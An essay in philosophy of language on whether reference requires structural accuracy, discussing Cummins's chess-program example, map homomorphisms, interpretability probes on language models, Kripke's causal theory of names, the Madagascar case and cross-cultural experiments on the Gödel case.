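# Does Reference Require Structural Accuracy in Representations?

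## Reference, accuracy and structure

Reference is the relation between a word or other representation and the thing it is about, which philosophers call its referent. The name "Barack Obama" refers to a particular man, and a sentence with that name as its subject is about him even if the sentence is false. Names are the standard example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) also lists concepts, mental maps and pictures among the things that can refer. We can also ask whether a state inside a brain or a computer refers to anything.

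People often refer to things they are badly wrong about. In an example from Saul Kripke, retold in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a speaker who believes that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein. Philosophers disagree about why the name still refers to him. Descriptivists appeal to the descriptions that speakers associate with a name, while causal theorists appeal to the chain of uses that leads back to the naming. A third tradition, concerned more with maps, scientific models and mental states than with names, appeals to structure that a representation shares with its object.

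A representation can be accurate or inaccurate only if something determines what it is about. A forecast of rain, for example, is wrong only if it is for some place and day on which no rain falls. A representation can also be about something it gets wrong. J. J. Thomson's early model of the atom, which modern physics rejects, was still a model *of the atom*, though a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) makes it a condition on any theory of how models represent that the theory distinguish misrepresentation from the absence of representation.

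So a representation can refer to something despite being somewhat inaccurate about it. How inaccurate can it be, and does it matter whether the inaccuracy is in its structure, meaning how its parts are related?

### Target and content

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) argued in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* that theories of representation had gone wrong by dealing with error last. For example, on the simple theory that a mental symbol means whatever causes it, a "cow" symbol caused by a horse means "cow or horse", so the person who took the horse for a cow has made no mistake. Cummins proposed to start with error and ask what a theory of representation must be like to allow it.

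His main example is a chess program in an endgame. The program stores each position as an eight-by-eight table, where every cell holds either a piece or a zero. A look-ahead routine tries a sequence of three moves: a step by the opposing king, a reply by the program's own king, and another step by the opposing king. To evaluate the sequence, the routine needs a table for the resulting position, P2, but it mistakenly builds one for a different position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, a drawn position in which the side to move has no legal move. The routine therefore scores the sequence as a stalemate, and the program rejects a good king move.

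The table represents P3 perfectly, and there would be no mistake if the calculation had called for P3. Cummins calls P2 the target, meaning what the program is using the table to represent on this occasion, and P3 the content, meaning how the table presents the board as being. An error occurs when the target does not satisfy the content. If the table's content also determined its target, the table would be about P3 and would represent it correctly. The program would then have made no representational error, so we could not cite one to explain its bad decision.

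So something other than the content must fix the target. In the chess program, the design fixes it. Suppose the programmer has set aside a variable named POSITION_AFTER_M, where M is the sequence of moves, and later steps of the program treat whatever table is stored there as the position after M. A table stored in that variable has the position after M as its target, whatever the table contains. The world often helps fix the target too. If a variable is for the current position, the target of its contents is whatever position is now on the board. Cummins thinks of perception in the same way. If a visual system has the function of representing the layout of the nearby scene, then the target of the representation it produces is the nearby scene, however inaccurate the representation is.

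Cummins rejects the view that the target is whatever the system would have to represent in order to succeed. Success depends on much besides any one representation, so there may be no content that would have ensured it. A wrong representation can also lead to success by luck, as when the program misjudges a move, discards it, and wins as a result. If success determined the target, we could not describe such a case as a lucky error.

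The distinction also separates error from falsehood. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily inside words than alone, and that the same is true of letters inside pronounceable non-words. Cummins imagines a student who has learned both facts but stored only the one about words, and who picks it in an examination that asks for the best description of the effect. The student's answer is true but still wrong, because the target was the more general statement. Accuracy is therefore always relative to a target, and a representation that is true of something may be quite wrong about its target.

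Cummins distinguishes a representation's target from its referent. If a visual system, misled by a mirror, produces a representation of someone's right hand when its target was the left, he says that the representation refers to the right hand and that this is why it is an error. But he adds that the *use* of a representation refers, in one straightforward sense, to its target. The stored chess table, in that variable and at that moment, is about the position after M. When people ask whether someone who misdescribes a thing still refers to it, they are asking about this relation between a representation in use and what it is then about.

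The chess program is an easy case because a programmer wrote it and named its variables, whereas nobody named the variables in a brain. Ruth Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, points out that Cummins's talk of what a system "intends" to represent is a metaphor, which he means to explain in terms of biological function, for instance by what natural selection favoured a mechanism for doing. The argument from the chess program does not depend on that further theory. It shows that error requires independently fixed targets, but not what fixes them in systems that no one designed part by part.

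### Structural correspondence

Maps represent partly by their layout. On an ordinary map, if one mark is to the left of another, the place it stands for is west of the place the other stands for. This is a structural correspondence. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes a structural correspondence as a mapping, or pairing, that preserves relations.

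In symbols, let *f* be a pairing that assigns a town to each mark on the paper. Write L(*m*, *n*) for "mark *m* is to the left of mark *n*", and W(*x*, *y*) for "town *x* is to the west of town *y*". The pairing is a structural correspondence for these two relations when, for every two marks *m* and *n*,

L(*m*, *n*) if and only if W(*f*(*m*), *f*(*n*)).

The relations on a map can share a pattern with the relations they represent without resembling them. For example, a weather map can use a scale of colours from blue to red to represent a scale of temperatures. The order of the colours matches the order of the temperatures, even though red ink is no hotter than blue ink.

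An isomorphism is a structural correspondence that pairs the items one to one and leaves none out on either side: each mark has its own town and each town its own mark. A homomorphism, as philosophers of representation commonly use the word, drops the demand that different marks stand for different things. Suppose that a map shows one town twice, with a dot for its station and another dot directly above it for its town hall, and that both dots stand simply for the town. Neither dot is to the left of the other, and the town is not to the west of itself, so the pattern survives although the pairing is no longer one to one. (Many mathematics textbooks ask for less again, and require only that the relation carry over in one direction.)

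These definitions are all or nothing, but real maps are mostly right, so it helps to have a measure that comes in degrees. If four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order from west to east, and a map shows them in the order A, C, B, D, then only B and C are reversed out of the six pairs of towns. The map preserves five of the six relations, and one can call that fraction its structural accuracy.

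The score of five out of six depends on reading the marks by their labels, with the second mark standing for C and the third for B. On a theory that ignores labels and intentions, each mark would instead stand for whichever town gives the map as a whole its best structural fit. The second mark would then stand for B and the third for C, so the map would score six out of six and the mapmaker would have made no mistake. No mapmaker could ever get the order of the towns wrong, because any row of four marks fits the four towns perfectly under one of the possible pairings, and on this theory that pairing is always the correct one. A richer map would leave some room for error, since if it also showed distances there might be no pairing that fitted all of them. But a mix-up still wouldn't count as an error if correcting it improved the fit, and those are exactly the mix-ups that matter to a traveller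 standing in B, which the map labels C.

Cummins makes the same point about the chess program. If fit determines what a representation is about, the representation cannot fit badly. A score can measure accuracy only if something other than fit, such as a printed label, a surveyor's visit or a convention, pairs the representation with what it is about.

We have to fix how the map is read as well as the pairing. If the four marks are printed in the order D, C, B, A, the map scores zero out of six when left means west, but six when left means east. Millikan raises this problem against Cummins, who held that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to. She objects that two things are isomorphic only relative to a choice of which parts to consider, which relations among those parts to consider, and how to match those of one thing with those of the other. The table in the chess program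 could stand for any chess position, given a suitable reading. Her solution is to use the reading that the representation's user has been designed, by selection or learning, to apply.

High scores are also easy to get by chance when the structure is small. There are 24 ways to assign four towns to four marks. A random assignment preserves three relations on average, and four of the 24 preserve five or more, so a mapmaker who labelled the marks at random would have a one in six chance of doing at least as well as the one above. Anyone who reports a good structural match should therefore be able to say how many relations could have been wrong.

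### Four claims about structure

With those terms in place, four claims about structural accuracy and reference come apart:

- Structural accuracy is necessary for reference: a representation whose internal relations fail to match a thing's is not about that thing.
- Structural accuracy is sufficient for reference: a representation is about whatever its internal relations match.
- Some minimum degree of structural accuracy is necessary: a representation can distort its referent, but below some point it stops being about it.
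- Structural accuracy bears only on accuracy: it affects how well a representation depicts its referent and has no part in settling what the referent is.

Taken strictly, the necessity claim implies that the map with B and C swapped is not a map of the four towns, which is hard to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scientific representation, few philosophers explicitly defend the bare view that a model represents all and only the things it is isomorphic to. The sufficiency claim has trouble when different systems share a structure. A swinging pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain kind of electric circuit, so a model of the pendulum would be equally about the circuit.

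The claim that reference requires a minimum of structural accuracy is more appealing, since a row of marks that shares no regularity with the towns hardly looks like a map of anything. But its defenders must explain where the minimum lies and why, and the reversed map, which scores zero, still looks like a map of the four towns by someone who confused east and west. Those who claim that structure bears only on accuracy avoid this difficulty, but they must name something else that fixes reference. One proposal, from Collins (2009) in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, is that a mental state's causal history determines what it refers to, while the structure it preserves determines how it represents that thing.

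Words complicate all four claims. The name "Einstein", for example, has no parts arranged like the parts of the man. If structure matters to what a name refers to, the structure must belong to something behind the name, such as the speaker's web of beliefs. Names, perceptions and maps may need different answers.

### Language models, probes and interventions

Language models raise the problem in a new setting, where researchers can measure the system's internal workings. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It produces text by choosing a likely continuation, adding it to the end, and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's numbers over an enormous body of text so that it gives a higher probability to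 the word that actually came next. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller selection, often example answers or human ratings of its answers, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers increasingly seek to improve models' abilities by refining this later stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international expert assessment.

For each piece of text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which researchers call an activation. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so some activations lie close together and others far apart. Williams says that "country", "town" and "city" may land near one another, while "income", "payment" and "costs" form a cluster elsewhere. In an early language model, subtracting the point for "man" from the point for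 "king" and adding the point for "woman" led roughly to the point for "queen". So distances in the network correspond structurally to similarities in the meanings of words. It remains an open question whether this correspondence extends to cities and kings themselves, as opposed to the words for them.

To look for such correspondences, researchers use probes. A probe is a simple model that reads a property off activations. A linear probe for latitude, for example, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

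estimated latitude = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a*'s are the activation the network computes for a city's name. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to give good estimates for a set of cities whose latitudes they know, then test the probe on other cities. If its estimates are still good, the activations contain information about latitude that a weighted sum can extract. Many features of language models seem to lie along directions of this kind, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence for this.

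A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, notes that probes give no causal guarantees. The researchers supplied the latitudes and fitted the probe's weights, and the network may never use the direction the probe found.

For that reason researchers also intervene by changing an activation directly and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In steering, they shift an activation along a chosen direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.9, and that the probability falls to 0.1 when the prompt names the Colosseum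 instead. The researchers run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.7, the replacement has restored three quarters of the lost probability, so that activation evidently carries something the model uses to answer.

A probe is like checking whether the marks on a traveller's map line up with the towns, and an intervention is like moving a mark to see whether the traveller goes somewhere else. Interventions can mislead too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the effect of steering depends heavily on the layer, the strength of the push and the prompts, and that a push along one direction may also activate a correlated feature. Even a clean result leaves open what the direction is about. If pushing the "latitude" direction makes a model place Lisbon further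 north, the model uses that direction in answering, but the direction might be about places on the earth or only about the words that people write near the names of northern cities.

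## The causal view that reference survives false beliefs

The simplest form of descriptivism ties each name to a single description. If "Aristotle" referred to whoever taught Alexander the Great, nobody could find out that Aristotle had not taught Alexander. In the late 1950s John Searle and Peter Strawson avoided this problem by replacing the single description with a cluster of descriptions, only some of which have to be true. Raatikainen writes in *Theories of Reference* that the cluster theory was the received view when Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan attacked it in the early 1970s.

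### The cluster theory

On this theory, a name refers to whatever fits enough of the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Some descriptions may count for more than others. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke compares them to stockholders in a corporation, some of whom have more votes because they hold more stock.

We can write the vote as a score. Suppose a speaker associates the properties φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ with a name, and that these have weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ that add up to 1. The score of an object *y* is the total weight of the properties it has:

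score(*y*) = the sum of *w*ᵢ over every property φᵢ that *y* has

If exactly one object scores more than a half, the name refers to that object. Otherwise it refers to nothing.

A reader might give a weight of 0.3 each to the descriptions that Aristotle taught Alexander, studied with Plato and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and 0.1 to the description that he came from Stagira. If historians discover that somebody else taught Alexander, Aristotle still scores 0.7 and the other man scores 0.3. The reader was referring to Aristotle all along and had one false belief about him. The cluster theory therefore allows misdescription, as long as the false descriptions carry less than half the weight.

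The theory also explains how people can name things far out of reach. Speaks (2005) points out in *Kripke's attack on descriptivism* that nobody flew to Venus and put a label on it. Yet people who know hardly anything about the planet can talk about it. A descriptivist can reply that these people have in mind a description that Venus fits.

Kripke broke the theory up into separate claims so that he could test them one at a time. Four of them concern reference:

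- The speaker believes that the cluster picks out exactly one thing.
- If exactly one thing has most of the properties, by weight, the name refers to it.
- If no single thing has most of them, the name does not refer.
- The speaker knows without investigation that the referent, if it exists, has most of them.

Kripke also rejects the claim that Aristotle *necessarily* had most of the properties in the cluster, because Aristotle might never have gone into philosophy or teaching at all. But a descriptivist can concede this and say that the descriptions only determine which man the name refers to, without giving the name's meaning. To refute this more modest theory, Kripke needs cases in which speakers refer to someone their descriptions don't pick out.

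### Ignorance and error

Kripke's example of ignorance is someone in the street who can say only that Richard Feynman is a physicist or something. This person doesn't believe that "a physicist" picks out exactly one man, so the cluster theory is wrong that speakers always have a uniquely identifying cluster of descriptions in mind. Every physicist also fits the description equally well, so the theory implies that the name, as this person uses it, refers to no one. Kripke thinks it plainly refers to Feynman. If the person asks whether Feynman won a Nobel Prize, the right answer depends on whether Feynman won one.

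Kripke requires that the descriptions a descriptivist uses to explain a name's reference not depend on that reference. "The man who discovered the theory of relativity" singles out Einstein, but many people who would offer this description could only say, if asked what the theory is, that it is Einstein's theory, so their description fails the requirement.

Many people have heard only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, which is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that any consistent system of axioms leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved). In his best-known case, Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. For a speaker whose cluster contains only the proof, Schmidt scores 1 and Gödel scores 0, so the theory implies that this speaker has been referring to Schmidt. Kripke says that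 "we simply are not." If he is right, a name does not always refer to whatever wins the vote.

Kripke follows this invented story with a real case. Many people think Giuseppe Peano discovered the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, but Richard Dedekind discovered them earlier. Kripke had heard that Peano credited Dedekind in a footnote. If the cluster theory were right, people who know nothing else about Peano would be referring to Dedekind when they say "Peano", and their sentence "Peano discovered the axioms" would be trivially true. In fact they are making a common mistake about Peano, which we correct by telling them that Peano did not discover the axioms.

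In other cases nobody fits the descriptions associated with a name. Kripke reports that biblical scholars generally think the prophet Jonah existed, although no one was swallowed by a big fish and Jonah may never have gone to Nineveh to preach. If they are even possibly right, a name can refer when no one fits most of its descriptions. Kripke also rejects the claim that speakers know without investigation that a name's bearer fits the descriptions. He believes that Gödel proved the theorem, but he knows this from the historical record, which could have turned out otherwise.

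Searle later replied that Kripke had refuted a straw man. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his reply, everything the speaker associates with a name fixes its reference, including what the speaker could not put into words. This helps with people we have met, since we may recognise a face we can't describe. It helps less with Gödel or Peano, whom most of us know only from a sentence or two. Beyond that, all we have in mind is something like "the man other people call by that name".

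One of the two descriptions of this sort that Kripke considers is "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Suppose everyone except one poorly informed speaker has learned that the axioms credited to Peano were Dedekind's. The man to whom people commonly attribute them is then Dedekind, but that speaker's false belief is still about Peano. The description is also circular if everyone relies on it. To attribute a proof to Gödel, somebody must already be referring to Gödel, and if each person meant only "whoever the rest of us credit", they would not be crediting anyone.

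Strawson suggests in a footnote that one speaker can borrow another's reference, so that by "Gödel" I mean the man Jones calls "Gödel". Kripke objects that people forget or misremember where they learned a name. He imagines a speaker who picked up "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but who thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Strawson's description would make this speaker refer to the spy. Kripke thinks he refers to the orator, because he actually got the name from people talking about the orator.

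### An initial naming and a chain of speakers

Kripke's own account starts from that last case. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. On the causal view, someone at the far end of this chain who uses the name refers to that child, even if he remembers nothing about how the name reached him and could not tell the child from a dozen other people.

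On this account, someone first attaches the name to a thing in an initial "baptism", usually by pointing at it but occasionally by describing it. Kripke's example of a description is Neptune, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. Each new speaker who learns the name must then intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Kripke says he would not meet this condition if he named his pet aardvark "Napoleon" because he liked the sound, although a causal chain would still run from the emperor to the aardvark's name.

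Raatikainen argues that some critics misunderstand the causal view when they take it to mean that a name refers to whatever causes someone to utter it, since what causes me to say "Aristotle" may well be a friend's question. He also stresses Michael Devitt's point that a speaker must intend to keep the reference when first borrowing the name, but need not think back to that occasion on each later use. Defenders of the causal view did not claim that a baptism is purely causal, either. Devitt and Kim Sterelny conceded that the person who introduces a name must have some general category in mind, such as "animal" or "material object", because pointing alone does not settle which of the things in that direction gets the name (the qua problem).

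Kripke denied that he had a theory, and admitted to being "sort of too lazy at the moment" to give exact conditions for reference. He knew that the conditions he had given were probably not sufficient. Suppose a teacher tells a class that "George Smith" squared the circle, using the first name that comes to mind, which happens to be his neighbour's. A chain runs from the neighbour to the pupils, but Kripke doubts that they have acquired a false belief about the neighbour. If a teacher instead tells pupils that Newton was the first to think that a force pulls things to the earth, Kripke has no doubt that they acquire a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him before.

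### What a speaker refers to and what the words refer to

Speakers can also refer successfully with a false description. In Donnellan's 1966 example, someone at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but the question is still about that man, and a friend who recognises him can answer it, even if the only person drinking a martini is someone else at the party.

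In *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*, Heck retells the story with champagne and argues that the case rests on how conversation works. If someone tells you that the man drinking champagne is a famous actor, you can learn that *this* man is a famous actor, even if you know he is drinking sparkling water. This would be hard to explain if the speaker had in no sense referred to him. But if you merely smell champagne and ask who is drinking it, hoping to get some, you have no particular person in mind, and your question is about whoever fits the description.

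Kripke explained the case by distinguishing two kinds of reference. The speaker's referent is the person the speaker means to talk about on that occasion. The semantic referent is whatever the words refer to in the speaker's language. At the party, the speaker's referent is the man with the water, and the semantic referent is the man who really has a martini. Devitt and others disagree. They think such descriptions are ambiguous, and that on one meaning the words themselves refer to the man with the water.

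A speaker can also use a name that refers to one person when the target of the remark, in Cummins's terms, is someone else. In another of Kripke's examples, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and remark that Jones is raking the leaves. In one sense they have referred to Smith, since he is the man they are watching and describing. But "Jones" still names Jones, and they will withdraw the remark when they learn who the man is. Whether we would withdraw a term on learning the truth also distinguishes a name from a description we use to identify its bearer. If historians exposed Gödel as a fraud, we would stop calling him the man who proved the incompleteness theorem but go on calling him "Gödel".

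So reference survives falsehood in two ways. At the party, the speaker can see the man and refers to him despite the false description, as long as both people know whom they are looking at. Speakers today can't see Peano, but a long-standing practice of using his name connects them to him, even if the few beliefs they have about him are mistaken.

### Madagascar

In 1973 Gareth Evans gave a counterexample to the causal view. "Madagascar", in a slightly different form, was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood sailors' reports and applied the name to the island off the coast. He meant to use it as his informants did, and later Europeans meant to use it as he did, so every link in the chain seems to meet Kripke's condition. The causal view then seems to imply that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland and that modern atlases are wrong to use it for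 the island. Michaelson (2022) describes this as perhaps the best-known worry about the causal theory.

The change seems to have been gradual. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) traces the name's history and dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, about two hundred years after Polo's death. So Polo's mistake alone did not give the name its new referent.

Evans concluded that reference depends on where a speaker's *information* comes from. A speaker associates a stock of beliefs with a name, and each belief has a causal source, which is the thing whose actions or features led people to hold that belief, through observation and testimony. Evans proposed that the speaker refers to the dominant source of these beliefs. The reports about coastlines, harbours and people that sixteenth-century Europeans associated with "Madagascar" came increasingly from the island, so their word came to refer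 to the island.

A belief can come from one object and be true of another. In Kripke's story, people believe that Gödel proved the theorem because Gödel took the credit for it, so Gödel is the source of their belief even though only Schmidt fits it. Evans can therefore keep a role for speakers' beliefs by asking which object they came from, without going back to the cluster theorist's question of which object they are true of.

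Evans thought dominance depends on more than the number of beliefs. For a person, information spread across a whole life could outweigh many details about one episode. He imagined that an impostor replaced Napoleon in 1814. Historians would still be using "Napoleon" to refer to the earlier man, and would falsely believe that he fought at Waterloo. But if the impostor had taken over much earlier, from an obscure army officer, nearly all of the historians' information would come from the impostor, and their name "Napoleon" would refer to him.

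Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, argues that Evans's proposal gives the wrong results when a speaker's information comes from the wrong source. Suppose a student muddles her lecture notes, so that most of what she has written under "Feynman" came from lectures about his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. If her own information determines whom she refers to, she refers to Gell-Mann when she says "Feynman". It seems better to say that she has many false beliefs about Feynman. Evans could reply that what her word refers to, as opposed to whom she has in mind, depends on how the people around her use it, but then the shared practice again determines the name's reference.

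One can also revise the causal view. Devitt allowed a name to have many groundings. On his view, people attach a name again each time they use it in its bearer's presence, so sailors who landed on the island and called it "Madagascar" gradually attached the name to it. *Madagascar revisited* similarly explains why this case differs from the Gödel case by distinguishing beliefs about a particular thing from beliefs that something or other fits a description. The sailors could have beliefs about the island itself, while the people who say "Gödel" in Kripke's story have had no contact with Schmidt and have no beliefs about him in particular. On any of these accounts, a thing can remain a name's referent even when speakers have many false beliefs about it, but it can lose the name if speakers increasingly deal with something else.

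### Experiments on the Gödel case

Kripke relied heavily on the judgement that in his story we are still talking about Gödel, and for thirty years most philosophers agreed. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, asked whether other people agree too. Earlier work in psychology had suggested that Westerners rely more on causation when they classify things, and East Asians more on similarity. Machery and colleagues therefore predicted that Westerners would give more answers that fit the causal view than East Asians would.

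They tested 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all in English. Each student read four short stories, two modelled on the Gödel case and two on the Jonah case. In one story, John has been taught only that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem, which Schmidt actually proved. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who got hold of Schmidt's manuscript and claimed credit for it.

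Each answer that fitted the causal view earned one point, so scores for the two Gödel stories ran from 0 to 2. The Western students averaged 1.13 and the Chinese students 0.63, a statistically significant difference. On the Jonah stories, the Western students averaged 1.23 and the Chinese students 1.32, which was not a significant difference. So most answers to the Jonah stories in both groups fitted Kripke's view that a name can refer even if no one satisfies the description.

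Many researchers repeated the experiment with variations. *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants and 8,959 answers. Most of the Western samples came from the United States and most of the East Asian ones from Hong Kong, with others from the Netherlands, France, Japan and Mongolia. The figures below are the percentages of answers that fitted the causal view.

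| Stories and question | Western participants | East Asian participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel story in the 2004 experiment, as Heck reports it | 58 | 29 |
| Gödel stories with the original design, pooled by van Dongen and colleagues | 55 | 36 |
| Gödel stories with a clarified question, pooled by van Dongen and colleagues | 66 | 39 |
| All stories, pooled by van Dongen and colleagues | 58 | 50 |

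The cultural difference on Gödel stories held up on average. In studies that compared the two groups directly using the original design, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely to give the causal answer (95 per cent confidence interval 1.20 to 1.54). But results varied widely between studies. For a new study of the same kind, van Dongen and colleagues predict a ratio between 1.03 (almost no difference) and 1.80. They were not surprised that one close replication, with 181 participants, did not find the effect. The two groups did not differ on other kinds of stories.

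Disagreement within each group matters at least as much to Kripke's argument as disagreement between the groups. In the original design, Western participants answered nearly half the time that John is talking about Schmidt. If those answers can be taken at face value, American undergraduates are almost evenly divided over what Kripke found obvious.

Kirk Ludwig and others objected that people's answers may not mean that, because "Who is John talking about?" could be a question about the speaker's referent or about the semantic referent, and only the latter bears on Kripke's argument. If John says that Gödel must have studied really hard, he has in mind whoever proved the theorem, and in that sense one could say that he is talking about Schmidt. Machery and Stephen Stich replied that the story mentions no particular remark of John's, so the question must be about the name itself.

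Heck tested that reply with a story about a girl called Grace, who believes her neighbour Bob's false tales of having been a professional baseball player. An old woman in the same building, whom Grace has never met, really did play professionally. Heck asked 39 people whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". The phrase itself fits only the old woman, and the story mentions no particular remark by Grace, yet 38 people chose Bob. People evidently do hear such questions as being about the speaker's referent. The result doesn't show how many participants heard the Gödel question that way, but it makes the answer "Schmidt" weak evidence for the cluster theory.

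Rewording the question has helped only a little. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood suspected that participants were unsure whether to answer from John's point of view or from that of the narrator, who knows about the fraud. So they asked whom *the participant* would take John to be talking about. Few studies have used this wording, but in those that have, the pooled Western figure rose to 66 per cent and the East Asian figure to 39 per cent, so a gap remained.

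Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, studied how people use names instead of asking them about reference. They prompted people to produce sentences containing names and concluded that the results "count decisively against" classical description theories. This is better evidence than answers to a questionnaire about what John is "talking about", because a theory of reference is meant to explain how people use names, and people can be wrong about how they use them.

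Jason Stanley objects to the whole line of attack in *What Kripke Should have Said*. He points out that Kripke expected the Gödel story to strike people as odd, and so moved straight on to Peano. Machery and colleagues did not try to show that mathematicians in Hong Kong think that "Peano" refers to Dedekind. Stanley adds that Kripke's other arguments against descriptivism would be overwhelming even without such cases. In the discussion below Stanley's post, Ron Mallon, one of the experimenters, agrees that the original study could not distinguish different views of reference from different readings of the question. He still thinks it telling that they had predicted the difference and its direction.

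Stanley seems right about descriptivism. The argument from ignorance doesn't depend on an invented story about a stolen manuscript. It needs only the ordinary fact that people talk about Feynman and Cicero without being able to single them out. And people who learn that Peano's axioms came from Dedekind conclude that they were wrong about Peano, not that they had been talking about Dedekind all along. The experiments are a stronger objection to basing a theory on philosophers' reactions to one invented story, a practice Machery and colleagues had criticized from the start.

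### How many of the beliefs can be false

The cluster theory holds that a name refers to someone only if at least half of the associated descriptions, by weight, are true of that person. Kripke's cases show that this is far too strict. A speaker can be wrong about the one achievement he associates with a name, or about every famous deed in the cluster, and still refer to the name's bearer.

Kripke goes further and says that false beliefs "may constitute the totality of your beliefs" about someone to whom you refer, but his examples don't establish this because some true beliefs remain in each. The man in the street is right that Feynman is a physicist. John is wrong about who proved the theorem but right that Gödel is a human being and that people credit him with it. Even in the case of Jonah, Kripke notes that scholars accept that he was a Hebrew prophet. These true beliefs can't be what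 picks out the referent, because they fit too many people or depend too much on other speakers' use of the name. But a belief can be necessary for reference without being enough to pick anything out, and these cases don't show that a speaker could refer to someone without any true beliefs about them.

Kripke also mentions a name for which the chain seems to have failed. "Santa Claus" goes back to a historical saint, but he thinks children who use it today probably do not refer to the saint. He suggests that somebody along the way stopped intending to keep the reference. But almost nothing the children believe fits the saint, and that could instead explain why the reference was lost. Kripke's cases also leave open whether someone refers to Feynman if they overhear his name, mean to use it as the others do, and take it for the name of a mountain.

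## The view that a core description must be true

Someone who points at a shoe and says "that" could mean the shoe, the type of shoe or the leather. We can usually read a pointing gesture in several ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the word "that" doesn't indicate which kind of thing the speaker means. So if the speaker says "I'll call that a *brogue*", it is unclear what the new word refers to. This is called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker might be naming the thing as a shoe or as a piece of leather. On the causal view, later speakers refer to whatever the first speaker named, so the view has to explain what determines which thing that was.

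### Naming something as a thing of some kind

Causal contact with a thing is not enough to fix what a word refers to. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, imagines someone who looks at a kitten and says "I dub you Felix". The name might refer to the whole cat, to the cat without its hair, or to the cat as it exists during those few seconds. A general word introduced this way might stand for being a mammal, feline, soft or orange. The speaker is in causal contact with all of these at once.

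Devitt and Sterelny require the first speaker to have a general category in mind, such as "animal". The category does not have to single out the referent, because only one animal is in front of the speaker. Thinking of it as an animal rules out other candidates for the referent, such as its hair or the last few seconds of its life.

Other philosophers have tried to do without any description. Max Deutsch compares naming to pouring hot acid into a glass beaker. The liquid breaks the glass because it is hot, not because it is acidic. Deutsch argues that, in the same way, an elephant causes someone to say "I'll call this an elephant" because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic replies that an effect usually depends on many properties. The beaker would also have survived if its glass had been thicker, and the speaker might have said nothing if the animal had looked less strange.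 A breakage can have many causes, but "elephant" is supposed to refer to one kind of thing.

Richard Miller suggested that meeting a sample gives the speaker an ability to recognise its kind, and that this ability determines which kind the speaker's word refers to. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, objects that people can name a kind whose members they can't reliably recognise. Anyone who meets a kangaroo has also met a marsupial, so we still need to know which kind the speaker had in mind.

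The first speaker, then, seems to need some idea of what sort of thing the name is for, but it is less clear that the idea has to be true. Deutsch thinks that if the creatures we call kangaroos turned out to be angels, "kangaroo" would refer to angels, though some philosophers disagree. Either way, "it is an animal" is a very minimal description, and words for things that nobody can point at seem to need a much more detailed one.

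### Phlogiston and the benefit of the doubt

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that combustible things supposedly contained and gave off as they burned. Modern chemists think that burning things take up oxygen from the air and that phlogiston does not exist. But if "phlogiston" had simply meant "whatever causes combustion", it would have referred to oxygen, and the chemists who denied that phlogiston exists would have been wrong. Any word introduced to mean "whatever causes" some phenomenon would refer as long as that phenomenon had a cause.

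Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* (2026), adapts an example from Berent Enç. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and says, "I'll call whatever destroyed my lettuces Snowwhite." The next morning his teacup is broken. Unless he has worked out something about the culprit, perhaps from teeth marks or footprints, he has no reason to say whether Snowwhite broke it. Hao concludes that Smith has nothing in mind for the name to refer to. That seems too strong. If a particular rabbit ate the lettuces, Smith may well have named it without being able to say anything useful about it. The phlogiston case is better evidence because "phlogiston" clearly failed to refer.

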